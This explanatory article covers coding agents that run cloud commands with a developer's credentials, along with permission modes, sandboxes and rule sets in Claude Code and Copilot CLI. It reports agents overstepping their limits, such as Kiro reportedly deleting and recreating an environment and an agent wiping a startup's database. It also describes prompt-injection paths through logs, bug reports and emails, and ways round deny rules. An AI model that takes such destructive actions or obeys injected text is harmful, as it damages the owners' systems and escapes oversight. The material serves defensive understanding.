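# Coding agents that run cloud commands without step-by-step human review

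## How a coding agent turns an instruction into cloud commands

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it repeatedly run commands and edit files until it finishes a task. Widely used examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI and GitHub Copilot CLI. All three run in a terminal, the text window where a user types commands to a computer. Their makers built them for programming, but a terminal can be used for much more than working on source code. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the product as able to help with anything a person can do from the command line.

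Engineers who keep an online service running do much of their work by typing commands. The service usually runs on computers, databases, storage and networks rented from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. Customers create, change and delete these resources by sending requests to a control plane, the shared interface to the whole infrastructure. Few engineers write those requests by hand. They type a short command into a command-line tool (CLI), which sends the request for them. A coding agent with access to the terminal can issue the same commands, so a complaint in ordinary English can lead it to change a firewall or delete a database without anyone having specified the commands.

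### The agent loop

*Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that reads a file, searches the web or runs a command in the shell (the program that interprets typed commands). The model only produces text. The harness, the program around the model, executes its tool calls, returns the results and applies permission rules. Strictly speaking, Claude Code and Copilot CLI are harnesses, and either can work with several models.

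*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's harness. The harness first assembles a prompt, the full text sent to the model. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the files and networks that commands may reach, the current directory and, last, the user's request. The model then returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, such as a call to run `ls`, which lists the files in a directory. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle ends when the model returns a message without a tool call. Bolin notes that a single turn, from the user's message to the final reply, could include hundreds of tool calls.

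The harness checks permissions after the model makes a call and before the call runs. Anthropic states that the model does not control the result of this check, because the rules in the settings determine what Claude Code will run, while instructions in the prompt affect only what the model attempts.

The model's information about a particular cloud account is limited to the text the harness has put in the prompt. If paying customers depend on a database, but neither the user nor any command output has mentioned this, the model chooses its next step without that information. Every model also has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can process at once. When a session nears that limit, the harness replaces the history with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost at that point, so a user cannot count on an early instruction like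 "leave production alone" remaining in the prompt.

Anthropic illustrates the loop with the request "fix the failing tests". Claude Code might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. The model chooses these steps to reach the outcome the user asked for. It does the same when the request concerns a cloud system, but mistakes there are harder to undo. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so a user can restore the earlier version with a keystroke or two. These checkpoints cannot cover databases, deployments or anything else on a remote system.

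### kubectl, Terraform and the provider's own tool

Most of the cloud commands in an agent's transcript come from three kinds of program.

The first, kubectl, controls Kubernetes, a system that runs software on a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes runs each program in a container, a package with everything the program needs, and groups containers into small units called pods. According to Kubernetes' *The kubectl command-line tool*, kubectl turns each command into one or more HTTP requests to the cluster's API server, which validates them, applies them to the stored state of the cluster and returns the result. Commands to read a log and to delete a deployment are both sent this way. A short command can have a large effect. For example, `kubectl delete pods --all` removes every pod in a namespace, a named partition of the cluster. If the user doesn't specify a namespace, kubectl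 uses the one in its configuration.

An engineer using Terraform writes files that list what a system should have, such as networks, databases and firewall rules. `terraform plan` compares the files with what exists and prints the resources to add, change and destroy. `terraform apply` makes those changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything the configuration manages. Providers don't allow some properties of a live resource to be changed, so Terraform applies an edit to one of them by deleting the resource and building a new one. A one-line edit can therefore delete a database, which the plan will show as a replacement.

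The files alone do not identify which of an account's many databases is the one on line 12. Terraform links each entry in the files to the identifier of one real resource in a record called the Terraform state. Some teams keep the state in a file called `terraform.tfstate` on a laptop, and others keep it in shared storage. The state determines which existing resources Terraform's commands can change or delete. If the state is empty, `terraform plan` proposes to build everything, including things that already run. If the state belongs to another system, `terraform destroy` deletes that system. `terraform apply` normally prints its plan and waits for someone to type "yes". The option `-auto-approve` skips this confirmation, and Terraform does not ask for it when the user applies a plan saved earlier to a file.

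The provider's own tool is the most direct of the three. The `aws` program has a command for nearly every operation AWS offers. For example, `aws rds describe-db-instances` lists databases and `aws rds delete-db-instance` deletes one. Google's `gcloud` and Microsoft's `az` do the same for their clouds.

| Tool | Commands that read | Commands that change something |
|---|---|---|
| `kubectl` | `get`, `describe`, `logs`, `events`, `top`, `diff` | `apply`, `create`, `set`, `scale`, `patch`, `rollout restart`, `drain`, `delete` |
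| `terraform` | `plan`, `show`, `output`, `state list` | `apply`, `destroy`, `import`, `state rm` |
| `aws` | most operations that begin with `describe-`, `list-` or `get-` | operations that begin with `create-`, `put-`, `modify-`, `terminate-` or `delete-` |

The sorting is rough. `kubectl exec` runs any command inside a running container, so its effect depends on that command. `kubectl config use-context` edits only a file on the user's machine, but it sends every later command to a different cluster. `terraform state rm` removes a resource from Terraform's record, so Terraform stops managing it, but doesn't delete the resource from the cloud. Reading can also do harm. `aws secretsmanager get-secret-value` changes nothing, but it prints a password into the conversation, where the next command can use it. In the Claude Code mode that checks commands automatically, Anthropic's default list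 of blocked actions includes both printing a live credential and running `terraform destroy`.

### Where the agent's authority comes from

A credential is a key, token or login session that proves to a system who is acting and what they may do. A coding agent on a developer's laptop usually has no cloud credential of its own. It runs under the developer's user account, so its commands can use the same logins as the developer's commands. Anthropic says Claude Code can run any command the user could run. GitHub warns that with automatic approval on, Copilot can run any shell command the user can, without asking first.

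The tools look for credentials in fixed places. kubectl reads a file named `config` in the `.kube` folder of the home directory, which can hold logins for several clusters, with one active at a time. The `aws` program and Terraform's AWS plug-in both check environment variables (named values that a session passes to every program it starts) and the file `~/.aws/credentials`. Because the agent's commands use these same credentials, the agent is logged in if the developer already is.

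The model can issue these commands without seeing a credential. The text `kubectl get pods` contains no password, because kubectl fetches the developer's credential and attaches it to the request. Keeping credentials out of the prompt therefore does little to limit what the agent can do with them. The API server checks the credential, which is the same whether a person or a model wrote the command.

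The scope of a credential or an instruction is the set of resources and actions it covers. An agent's credential rarely has the same scope as its instruction. "Fix the staging API" covers one service in a test environment, while the login the agent uses may cover the whole company account. Willison narrowed the gap by hand when he wanted Claude Code to measure how fast an application started at the hosting company Fly.io. He created a separate organisation there for the investigation, gave it a budget of five dollars and issued a key that could only create or change applications inside it, which is much narrower access than a developer's everyday login tends to give.

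### One request, eight commands

In an invented but ordinary example, a company runs a live version of its service for customers, called production, and a copy for tests, called staging. One part of the service, the API, answers requests from other programs. A developer opens a coding agent in a folder with the Terraform files for staging, on a laptop that holds logins for Kubernetes and AWS, and types "the staging API keeps crashing, fix it".

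| Command | What the model had to go on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. `kubectl get pods -n staging` | The request mentions staging and an API | Reads |
| 2. `kubectl logs api-6f9c --previous -n staging` | The pod `api-6f9c` has restarted 14 times | Reads |
| 3. `aws rds describe-db-instances` | The log ends with a timed-out connection to the database `staging-db` | Reads |
| 4. `aws ec2 describe-security-groups --group-ids sg-41` | The database is up, behind the firewall `sg-41` | Reads |
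| 5. `terraform plan -out=fix.tfplan` | The firewall has no rule that admits the cluster | Reads the cloud, saves a plan file on the laptop |
| 6. `terraform apply fix.tfplan` | The Terraform files do contain such a rule, and the plan shows 1 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy | Writes |
| 7. `kubectl rollout restart deployment/api -n staging` | Terraform has created the rule | Writes |
| 8. `kubectl get pods -n staging` | Kubernetes has begun to replace the pods | Reads |

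The eighth output shows the new pods running without restarts, and the model closes the turn with a message about a missing firewall rule.

The developer named none of these commands and didn't mention a database, a firewall or Terraform. Six of the eight commands only read from the cloud, and each follows sensibly from the output before it. Any trouble would come from the sixth. If a colleague had removed the firewall rule by hand the evening before, after a security alarm, and had not yet updated the Terraform files, the plan would look the same. None of the commands would have revealed the colleague's reason, and the agent would reopen a path that had been closed on purpose.

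An overeager action is a step that the agent takes to complete the task but that goes beyond what the user authorized. Whether the sixth command is one is debatable. "Fix it" could cover restoring a rule that the team's own files prescribe, but a stricter reader would say that changing the firewall around a database needs separate approval. Almost anyone would agree that the instruction covers restarting the API.

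The commands also differ in their blast radius, the engineering term for how much damage an action can do if it is wrong. The restart interrupts one test service for a few seconds. The sixth command, `terraform apply fix.tfplan`, opens one database to one cluster, but only because that is what the plan file contained. If the plan had included replacing the database, exactly the same command would have deleted data. Anyone who approves it without seeing the fifth command's output can't know what it will change.

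### From a prompt for every action to none

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum of approval modes, from confirmation of every action to fully autonomous execution.

Under the strictest settings, the tool asks the user to approve an action before running it. This request is called a permission prompt, and in Claude Code it includes the command and a short description. A few commands run without a prompt even under these settings. Anthropic mentions `ls`, `cat`, `grep` and the read-only forms of git, among others, but none of the three cloud tools, so the developer in the example should expect eight prompts.

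Settings can reduce the number of prompts. An allow rule lets a kind of command run without a prompt, and a deny rule forbids it. In Claude Code, the rule `Bash(kubectl get *)` allows every command that begins with `kubectl get`. Putting the star right after `kubectl`, as in `Bash(kubectl *)`, would also allow `kubectl delete`. Deny rules take precedence over allow rules, however specific the allow rule is, so a deny rule for `Bash(aws *)` blocks even `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files. With allow rules for the `get` and `logs` commands of kubectl and the two `describe` commands of `aws`, the developer would see three prompts instead of eight, for the plan, the apply and the restart. Copilot CLI has rules of the same kind.

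More autonomous modes let actions run without asking the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, which is now the default for terminal sessions, a second model decides whether an action may run. In Copilot CLI's autopilot mode, the agent continues from step to step without waiting for the user. In bypass mode, the agent runs everything without prompts or checks, with a few exceptions. Claude Code, for example, still applies deny rules and asks the user before running destructive commands, such as one that would delete the home directory.

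Anthropic advises users to use bypass mode only in isolated environments without internet access. It is unclear how many follow this advice, but Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that 25 percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Willison says people want it because agents reach a solution by trying things, often many things, and stopping at every command removes most of that advantage. His impression is also that most people who let an agent run unattended do so on their own machine and hope to catch mistakes in time. In the example, a developer in bypass mode would see nothing to approve between the request and the closing message.

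### Prompt injection and the sandbox

The harness appends command output to the same prompt that holds the developer's request, and other people can write some of that output. This allows prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the agent reads to redirect what it does. The second command in the example prints an application log. If the staging API writes failed requests to its log, anyone who can send it a request can put a sentence there, such as a fake note from the operations team requesting the contents of a credentials file. Models often ignore such text, but when one follows it, the agent acts for the attacker with the developer's logins.

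A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems a command can reach. The operating system enforces these limits on the running program, so unlike a permission rule, they don't depend on how the command is worded. Claude Code's sandbox, described in Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, lets commands write only to the project folder and asks the user before a command contacts a new internet domain. Anthropic argues that neither restriction is enough alone, because a hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to remote machines, and one with unrestricted file access could tamper with the system to gain network access.

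By default, sandboxed commands can reach credentials because they can read almost the entire computer, including `~/.aws/credentials`, and inherit the session's environment variables. The programming blog Arrange Act Assert recommends a newer group of settings that blocks access to named credential files and removes sensitive variables before each command runs. However, without the AWS login, the third command in the example fails, and so does the repair.

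The sandbox also has technical problems with cloud tools. On macOS, `terraform` and `gcloud` may fail certificate checks inside it, and Anthropic usually recommends running them outside. `kubectl` can run inside, but it can't reach the cluster until the user adds its address to the allowlist. After that, the sandbox's network filter lets both `kubectl get` and `kubectl delete` through, because it checks only the hostname and does not inspect encrypted traffic.

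## What changes when one session can act on several systems

The staging repair needed two logins, one for Kubernetes and one for AWS. A developer's laptop may hold several more, such as logins for GitHub, a payment provider and an internal wiki. Someone granted each login with one system in mind. A coding agent can use all of them in a single session, and it can put what it reads in one system into a command for another.

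### Access that leads to more access

At the start of a session, the agent can do anything that at least one of its credentials allows. A login that can read customer files and a key that can publish code may each be reasonable, but together they allow the agent to publish customer files, and perhaps nobody has considered the combination. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the same concentration of permissions in servers built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. One server can hold the permissions of every tool behind it, so an attacker who takes over the server gains them all.

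A session's combined access can also grow as it runs, because a command's output may contain another credential. Suppose the staging API sends test orders to a payment provider using a key stored in the cluster. The command `kubectl get secret payment-key -n staging -o yaml` prints that key in base64, which anyone can decode. If someone stored the live key there instead of the test key, an agent that was only reading from the staging cluster can now issue refunds to real customers.

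Finding a session's full reach requires listing everything its credentials can read, looking there for more credentials, and repeating until no new ones turn up. Few developers are likely to do this before typing a request. A sandbox on the laptop may not help, because the agent can still misuse remote services through legitimate credentials, as *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out.

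### Commands that are harmless one at a time

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a monthly export fails on some records, and to add a test for the bug. After some searching, the agent runs these commands:

1. `aws s3 cp s3://exports/june.csv tests/data/` copies the file that caused the failure from cloud storage into the project folder.
2. `git add tests/data/june.csv` selects the file for the next saved version of the project.
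3. `git commit -m "Add test for export bug"` saves that version on the laptop.
4. `git push` uploads it to the code host.

Developers run commands like these every day. If `june.csv` contains the names and addresses of real customers and the repository is public, the four commands together publish personal data. A permission prompt for the last command shows only `git push`, and an allow rule cannot distinguish this push from any other. To object, a reviewer would need to know what the file contains, that it is now in the project folder and who can see the repository, none of which the command shows.

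Something similar can happen when a person reviews code. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which makes code-review software, told Fortune (2026) about code from an AI assistant that looked perfectly valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's system. He said the code might have passed a quick review and would have taken down the production database.

Asking for approval more often doesn't necessarily help. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* warns that if every action needs human approval, the volume of decisions may overwhelm reviewers, who then approve by reflex. AWS adds that this shifts liability to people who are set up to fail. It recommends reserving human approval for actions with serious consequences. That works if someone can recognise those actions in advance, but in the export example the action was an ordinary `git push`.

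### Separate logs

A week later, the company finds the file in its public repository and wants to know how it got there. CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests, shows that the developer downloaded `june.csv`, if the company has switched on logging for reads of individual files. The code host's log shows that the same developer pushed a commit. Neither log contains the request that started the session or the steps on the laptop that connect the two events. Those are in the agent's transcript, if it still exists. *AI Identity* calls this problem "fragmented audit".

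The logs may also not show that an agent was involved. According to AWS's *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol*, when an agent works through an MCP server that AWS operates, the log entry includes the server's name alongside the developer's role. An `aws` command that the agent runs in the shell leaves no such marker, so the developer may have to explain actions they never saw.

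In GitHub's audit log, events from an agent session carry a flag, a session identifier and the name of the person who started the session, which helps an investigator reconstruct what the agent did on GitHub. An AWS log entry for a shell command from the same session has no matching identifier, so the investigator has to match the entries in the two logs by time and user name. This is easy for one download and one push, but much harder if the developer was also working by hand or running several agents at the time.

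### No common undo

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, but no transaction covers a company's database, its Kubernetes cluster and its payment provider together.

When an agent acts on several systems, each has its own way to undo a change, and undoing a change in one can leave another in a worse state. For example, an agent moving a billing program to a new data format might delete a column from the database, deploy a new version of the program and start the job that charges customers, which charges 300 people twice. `kubectl rollout undo` restores the old version of the program within a minute or so, but that version needs the deleted column. Restoring last night's backup brings back the column and loses today's orders. The payment provider can refund the money, though by then the customers have received two receipts.

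Interrupting the agent partway through a change can also leave the system broken. If the developer stops it after it has deleted the column but before it has deployed the new version, the old program keeps running against a database it can no longer use.

Records in other systems can help with recovery, but people have to piece the data back together by hand. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, reconstructed bookings from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations after an agent deleted its production data.

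### Text in one system, action in another

Prompt injection becomes more serious when an agent reads from a system that many people can write to and holds a login for one that few people are allowed to use. Anyone with a free account can usually file a bug report on a public code repository. If an agent reads that report on a laptop with an AWS login, the person who filed it may be able to influence an AWS account they were never given access to. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* lists issue descriptions, web pages and the README files of third-party packages among the texts that can redirect an agent.

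Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority, and someone else tricks it into using that authority for them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces an example with two agents:

- A user authorises one agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
- One of the messages contains text that asks for a side effect, such as a payment.
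- The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but does not pass on the restriction that the task was only to read.
- The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

The last service in the chain can check who is calling, but it can't tell whether the user or the text of an email prompted the call. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this as an authorized agent being put to a use that was not intended.

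Text can lead to a wrong action even when no attacker is involved. In March 2026, Amazon described an incident in its retail business in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed systems that let a user's error spread further than it should have, and said the cause was unrelated to AI. Still, the old wiki page affected a live shop through a tool that presented its contents as advice. The engineer read that advice before acting and could have rejected it. An agent with access to both the wiki and the shop's systems could read the page and run a command without anyone reviewing the advice first.

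### How small error rates add up

Call a step consequential if getting it wrong would do real damage, and suppose each such step goes wrong with probability p. It then goes right with probability 1 − p. If the steps are independent of one another, all n steps in a session go right with probability (1 − p)^n, and the probability of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 1% and n = 50, this is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. The table gives the result for other values.

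| Chance of error per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

The 1 percent error rate is illustrative, not measured. The calculation should count only commands that change something, since most commands in a session only read. In the staging repair, two of the eight commands changed something in the cloud, so a 1 percent error rate for each gives a risk of about 2 percent. Work across several systems tends to involve more of these changes. A session with 50 of them would need an error rate of about one in a thousand per change to keep the risk below 5 percent.

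Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because errors in the same session often share a cause. An agent that has mistaken the production cluster for the staging cluster will probably get its next ten commands wrong as well. In the extreme case, a false assumption at the start of 1 percent of sessions makes all 50 steps in those sessions wrong, and the other sessions contain no errors. Each step still has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the average is still 0.5 errors per session, but only 1 percent of sessions contain an error, compared with 39 percent if errors were independent.

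If errors cluster, the formula overstates how many sessions go wrong and understates how badly they do. It can also understate how many go wrong, though by less, when errors are spread more evenly across sessions. With these numbers, at most 50 percent of sessions can contain an error, which happens if no session contains more than one. Clustering seems more likely for coding agents, because each command builds on the output of earlier ones and the same false assumption stays in the prompt.

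When an agent can act on several systems in one session, one wrong assumption can cause damage in each of them. An agent that mistakes a real customer's account for a test account might delete the customer's records from the database, cancel the subscription at the payment provider and close the support tickets. The company would then have to repair each system separately.

Dependence between errors also makes a second check less useful, because a reviewer that tends to make the same mistakes as the agent will catch fewer errors. A reviewer that caught nine in ten errors at every step, whatever their cause, would cut the error rate per step from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and the risk of at least one error in a 50-step session from 39 percent to 5 percent. In its advice on reviewing code, AWS warns that two sessions of the same model can miss the same problems, and recommends using a different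 model for the review where practical. The same reasoning should apply to a model that checks commands.

### Same permissions, same risk?

The developer could have typed every command in these examples. One could therefore argue that an agent with a person's permissions adds no new risk, and that any accident comes from permissions that were too broad for anyone. Amazon argued along these lines in February 2026, after press reports linked its coding agent, Kiro, to an interruption of an AWS service.

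Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* that a system AWS customers use to explore their costs was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had allowed the coding agent Kiro to make certain changes, and it had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. They also said that the engineers, who would normally need a second person's approval, had not needed it for these changes.

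In a reply on its website, Amazon called the interruption brief and extremely limited, and attributed it to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". By its account, the event affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of AWS's 39 geographic regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon wrote that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It had told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Palyekar and Sultan (2026), in *Amazon's cloud was hit by two outages involving AI tools in December*, report that Amazon gave Reuters a similar statement, which placed the event in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China.

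The clearest factual dispute is over a second incident. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times of at least two production outages in recent months, and three employees linked the earlier one to Amazon Q Developer, an older Amazon assistant. Reuters dates both outages to December, but the Financial Times gives that date only for the one involving Kiro. Amazon told the newspaper that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", then wrote on its website that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident affected only an internal system that Amazon doesn't count as part of AWS, but neither side has published enough to tell.

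The 13-hour duration and the claim that Kiro chose to delete the environment both come from the Financial Times's unnamed sources. Amazon's statement doesn't address either. The newspaper also mentions an internal postmortem, which would presumably clarify both points.

Amazon and the employees disagree less about the rest than the tone of their exchange suggests. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved, though it called this a coincidence. Both describe an agent that worked with an engineer's permissions, and Amazon adds that these were broader than they should have been. If both accounts are right, the Cost Explorer interruption required both a role that could delete the environment and an agent that decided to delete it. Calling the event "user error" or "AI error" means choosing one of these two necessary conditions, which is a judgement about responsibility that more facts about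 December would not settle. That judgement influences what the company changes afterwards. Amazon trained its staff and made peer review mandatory for access to production. Both measures fit its own diagnosis, and peer review would also help against an agent's bad decision.

Amazon's claim that a person could have caused the same interruption is almost certainly true. Permissions limit how much damage a user can do, and a person and an agent with the same permissions have the same limit. But risk also depends on how likely each is to do the damage, and on whether anyone can step in before it is done.

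In its security guidance of April 2026, AWS explains why an agent may differ from a person in judgement and speed. Companies often give developers broad permissions because they rely on the developers' judgement as a safeguard. A developer may have the right to delete every stored file and still recognise which ones belong to production. AWS writes that an agent with the same role acts without that judgement and can make thousands of requests in seconds. In one of its hypothetical examples, an agent analysing storage costs wrongly concludes that production data is unused and deletes it to save money. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* adds that people pause or ask when something seems unusual, while agents might not notice the ambiguity or understand a limit that nobody has written down.

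AWS partly supports the objection in the same documents. It says that agents don't require a new security paradigm and that existing rules, such as granting the least access a task needs, still apply. Amy Herzog, the chief information security officer of AWS, told Computer Weekly that these basics have not changed but that the stakes are higher when no human is involved. On this view, the remedy is to give the agent narrower permissions, as the objection proposes, but it is a mistake to treat the agent as just another user of the developer's role.

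Whether the agent is riskier than an engineer, and by how much, depends on error rates. Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its public statement contains no figures. People also delete the wrong things, fall for fraudulent emails and get careless late in the day. An agent could well have a lower error rate per step than a tired engineer and still cause more accidents, because it takes more steps. If an engineer takes 50 consequential steps in a day with a 1 percent chance of error at each, the formula gives a 39 percent chance of at least one error. An agent with half that error rate and five times as many steps reaches 71 percent. But it has also done five times the work, so a company could reasonably prefer the agent if it could tolerate the worst single error.

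## GitHub Copilot CLI: approval by rules about commands

GitHub Copilot CLI limits what an agent does with the developer's logins mainly by checking each action before it runs. Most of these checks compare the command's text with a list of rules. According to GitHub (2026), the product entered public preview in September 2025 and became generally available to Copilot subscribers in February 2026.

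### The order of the checks

Two options determine which tools are available to the model. `--available-tools` limits it to a list, and `--excluded-tools` removes individual tools. According to GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*, the model can't use a tool outside the available set even if another option allows it. These options give only coarse control over cloud work, because kubectl, Terraform and the `aws` program all run through the same tool, `bash`.

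Copilot CLI runs searches, file reads and read-only shell commands without an approval prompt. The guide doesn't list the read-only commands, so a developer can't tell from it whether `kubectl get` is one of them. Calls to MCP servers need explicit permission even when they only read data, according to GitHub's *Command-line commands*.

In manual approval mode, the harness prompts the user for approval before most other actions. The user can allow the command once, approve the tool for the rest of the session, or refuse and suggest something else. Approving the tool also approves other commands that use it. In GitHub's example, a user who approves `rm` for the session when prompted about deleting one file has also approved `rm -rf ./*`, which deletes everything in the folder. If Copilot CLI treats kubectl the same way, approving the tool when prompted about `kubectl get pods` also approves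 `kubectl delete`. In assisted mode, a second model approves the requests it classifies as safe, much as in Claude Code's auto mode.

Allow and deny rules work much as they do in Claude Code, and deny rules again take precedence. For example, combining `--allow-tool='shell(git:*)'` with `--deny-tool='shell(git push)'` allows every git command except `git push`.

A user can also save an approval by choosing "don't ask again in this repo". Copilot CLI stores it in `permissions-config.json` and applies it to that Git repository, or to the current directory if there is no repository. Because the approval is tied to a folder rather than a cloud account, one given while working on staging still applies if the developer later connects to production from the same folder. The command `/reset-allowed-tools` clears the saved tool approvals for the current location.

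The `--allow-all-tools` option lets every tool run without approval. The `--allow-all` option, or `--yolo`, also turns off the checks on file paths and web addresses. GitHub strongly recommends using these options only in an isolated environment and tells users never to create a shortcut that applies them every time the CLI starts.

Deny rules still work with these options, and GitHub gives an example that allows everything except `rm` and `git push`. Such a list blocks only the commands it names, so an agent that can't use `rm` can delete the same files with `find . -delete` or a few lines of Python.

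The path and address checks are also weak protection for a cloud account. Copilot CLI looks for text in a shell command that resembles a file path or a URL, and it checks URLs only for selected programs, such as `curl` and `wget`. GitHub warns that Copilot CLI doesn't detect URLs in configuration files. kubectl normally reads its login and the cluster's address from such a file, so `kubectl delete deployment api` contains no path or URL to check.

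### Permission to act and permission to continue

In standard mode, Copilot stops and waits when the user has to decide something. In autopilot mode, it continues until it considers the task complete, a problem prevents further progress, the user presses Ctrl+C, or it reaches a limit on continuations. There is no limit by default, but the option `--max-autopilot-continues 10` sets it to ten continuation messages.

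The limit prevents endless loops and controls cost, but it does little to reduce damage. The agent can call several tools between continuation messages, and a single `terraform destroy` can delete a whole system before the first message.

Autopilot does not by itself give the agent permission to run commands that need approval. GitHub distinguishes it from two other settings that are easy to confuse with it:

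| Setting | Commands that would need approval | Who starts the next step |
|---|---|---|
| `--allow-all` in standard mode | Run | The user, when Copilot reaches a decision point |
| `--no-ask-user` in standard mode | Follow the permissions in effect | The user, though Copilot asks no clarifying questions |
| Autopilot with limited permissions | Copilot denies them | Copilot |
| Autopilot with all permissions | Run | Copilot |

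When a user enters autopilot without having granted all permissions, a menu offers to enable them and marks this choice as recommended. GitHub recommends it because, without them, Copilot denies every request that needs approval and may not finish the task.

For cloud work, limited permissions seem the better choice, because forgetting an allow rule leaves the agent stuck, while forgetting a deny rule with all permissions enabled could mean losing a database. GitHub also advises against autopilot for vague instructions and for tasks that need judgement along the way, and "the staging API keeps crashing, fix it" arguably fits both descriptions.

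According to Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the November 2026 versions can combine autopilot with the assisted mode. If that mode denies an action, the user can ask for one retry in a later message, and the retry goes through review again.

### A rule set for inspecting and planning

Suppose a developer wants an agent to inspect a cluster and plan Terraform changes, but not apply them. In Copilot CLI's syntax, the rules might look like this:

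```shell
copilot \
  --available-tools='bash,view,grep,glob,edit,ask_user' \
  --allow-tool='shell(kubectl get:*), shell(kubectl describe:*)' \
  --allow-tool='shell(kubectl logs:*)' \
  --allow-tool='shell(terraform plan), shell(terraform plan:*)' \
  --deny-tool='shell(terraform apply), shell(terraform apply:*)' \
  --deny-tool='shell(terraform destroy), shell(terraform destroy:*)' \
  --deny-tool='shell(kubectl apply:*), shell(kubectl delete:*)'
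```

The first option leaves out web access and subagents, which the main agent can start. It keeps `ask_user`, which lets the agent ask the user a question. Each Terraform command appears in two forms because GitHub defines `:*` as matching the words before it followed by a space, and `terraform apply` also works with nothing after it. Edits to the Terraform files match no rule, so Copilot asks about each one. Reading those edits before the agent runs `terraform plan` is worthwhile because a Terraform file can name an external program as a data source, and `terraform plan` may run it. The `kubectl get` rule also lets the agent print secrets.

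It is uncertain whether these patterns work. GitHub's command reference describes the syntax in general terms, but its shell examples with subcommands all use git. In October, GitHub (2025) announced patterns for shell commands with the example `shell(npm run test:*)`, which suggests that they work for other programs, but the configuration guide describes subcommand rules only for git and GitHub's own tool, `gh`.

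In April 2026, a user of version 1.0.21 reported that a rule for `git status` worked, but that neither `shell(docker ps)` nor `shell(docker ps:*)` allowed `docker ps`. It is unclear whether GitHub has fixed this. The configuration guide still mentioned only git and `gh` in late November.

In manual mode, if the allow rules above don't match the intended commands, the developer sees more prompts than expected. If the deny rules don't match, `terraform apply` still leads to a prompt because no allow rule covers it, unless the developer has already approved Terraform for the session or the repository. With `--allow-all-tools`, Terraform would apply the plan without a prompt if the deny rules didn't match.

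To test the deny syntax with a harmless command, a developer can start Copilot with `--allow-all-tools --deny-tool='shell(terraform version:*)'` and ask it to run `terraform version -json`. If the command runs, rules of this form don't work for Terraform in that version of Copilot.

A more reliable option is `--deny-tool='shell(terraform)'`, which has the same form as GitHub's documented rule for `rm` and should forbid Terraform altogether. The developer then runs `terraform plan` by hand and saves the output in a file for the agent to read.

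Subcommand rules would be too coarse for AWS even if they worked for every program as they do for git. GitHub describes them as applying to the first subcommand, which is `rds` in both `aws rds describe-db-instances` and `aws rds delete-db-instance`. One rule would therefore cover both listing databases and deleting them.

A rule can also miss a command because of how the command is worded. `terraform -chdir=live apply` applies the configuration in the folder `live`, but it doesn't begin with `terraform apply`. A project's own script, started with `make deploy`, might run the same command without Terraform's name appearing. Under the rule set above, both should lead to a prompt, but they may run without one if the developer has allowed all tools.

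Rules copied from Claude Code need a different ending to work in Copilot CLI. In May 2026, Copilot CLI treated the star in `shell(jq *)` as an ordinary character rather than a wildcard, so the rule allowed no normal use of `jq`, a data-processing program. A copied `kubectl get *` rule would probably fail the same way.

### The same command on another system

Even a perfect match between rule and command leaves open which system the command will affect. All three cloud tools can take their target from settings outside the command:

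| Command | What selects the target | How the target can change |
|---|---|---|
| `kubectl delete pod api-6f9c` | The current context, a named combination of cluster and login | `kubectl config use-context production` |
| `terraform apply` | The current workspace, which selects one of several states for the same files | `terraform workspace select production` |
| `aws rds delete-db-instance --db-instance-identifier api-db` | The current profile, a named set of AWS settings and credentials | `export AWS_PROFILE=production` |

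An approved command can affect the wrong environment without the agent changing anything. Suppose the agent is restarting programs in staging while the developer opens a second terminal window, switches kubectl to production to check something, and forgets to switch back. Because both windows normally use the same configuration file, the agent's next `kubectl rollout restart deployment/api` restarts the live service. Another permission prompt would show the same text the developer approved ten minutes earlier.

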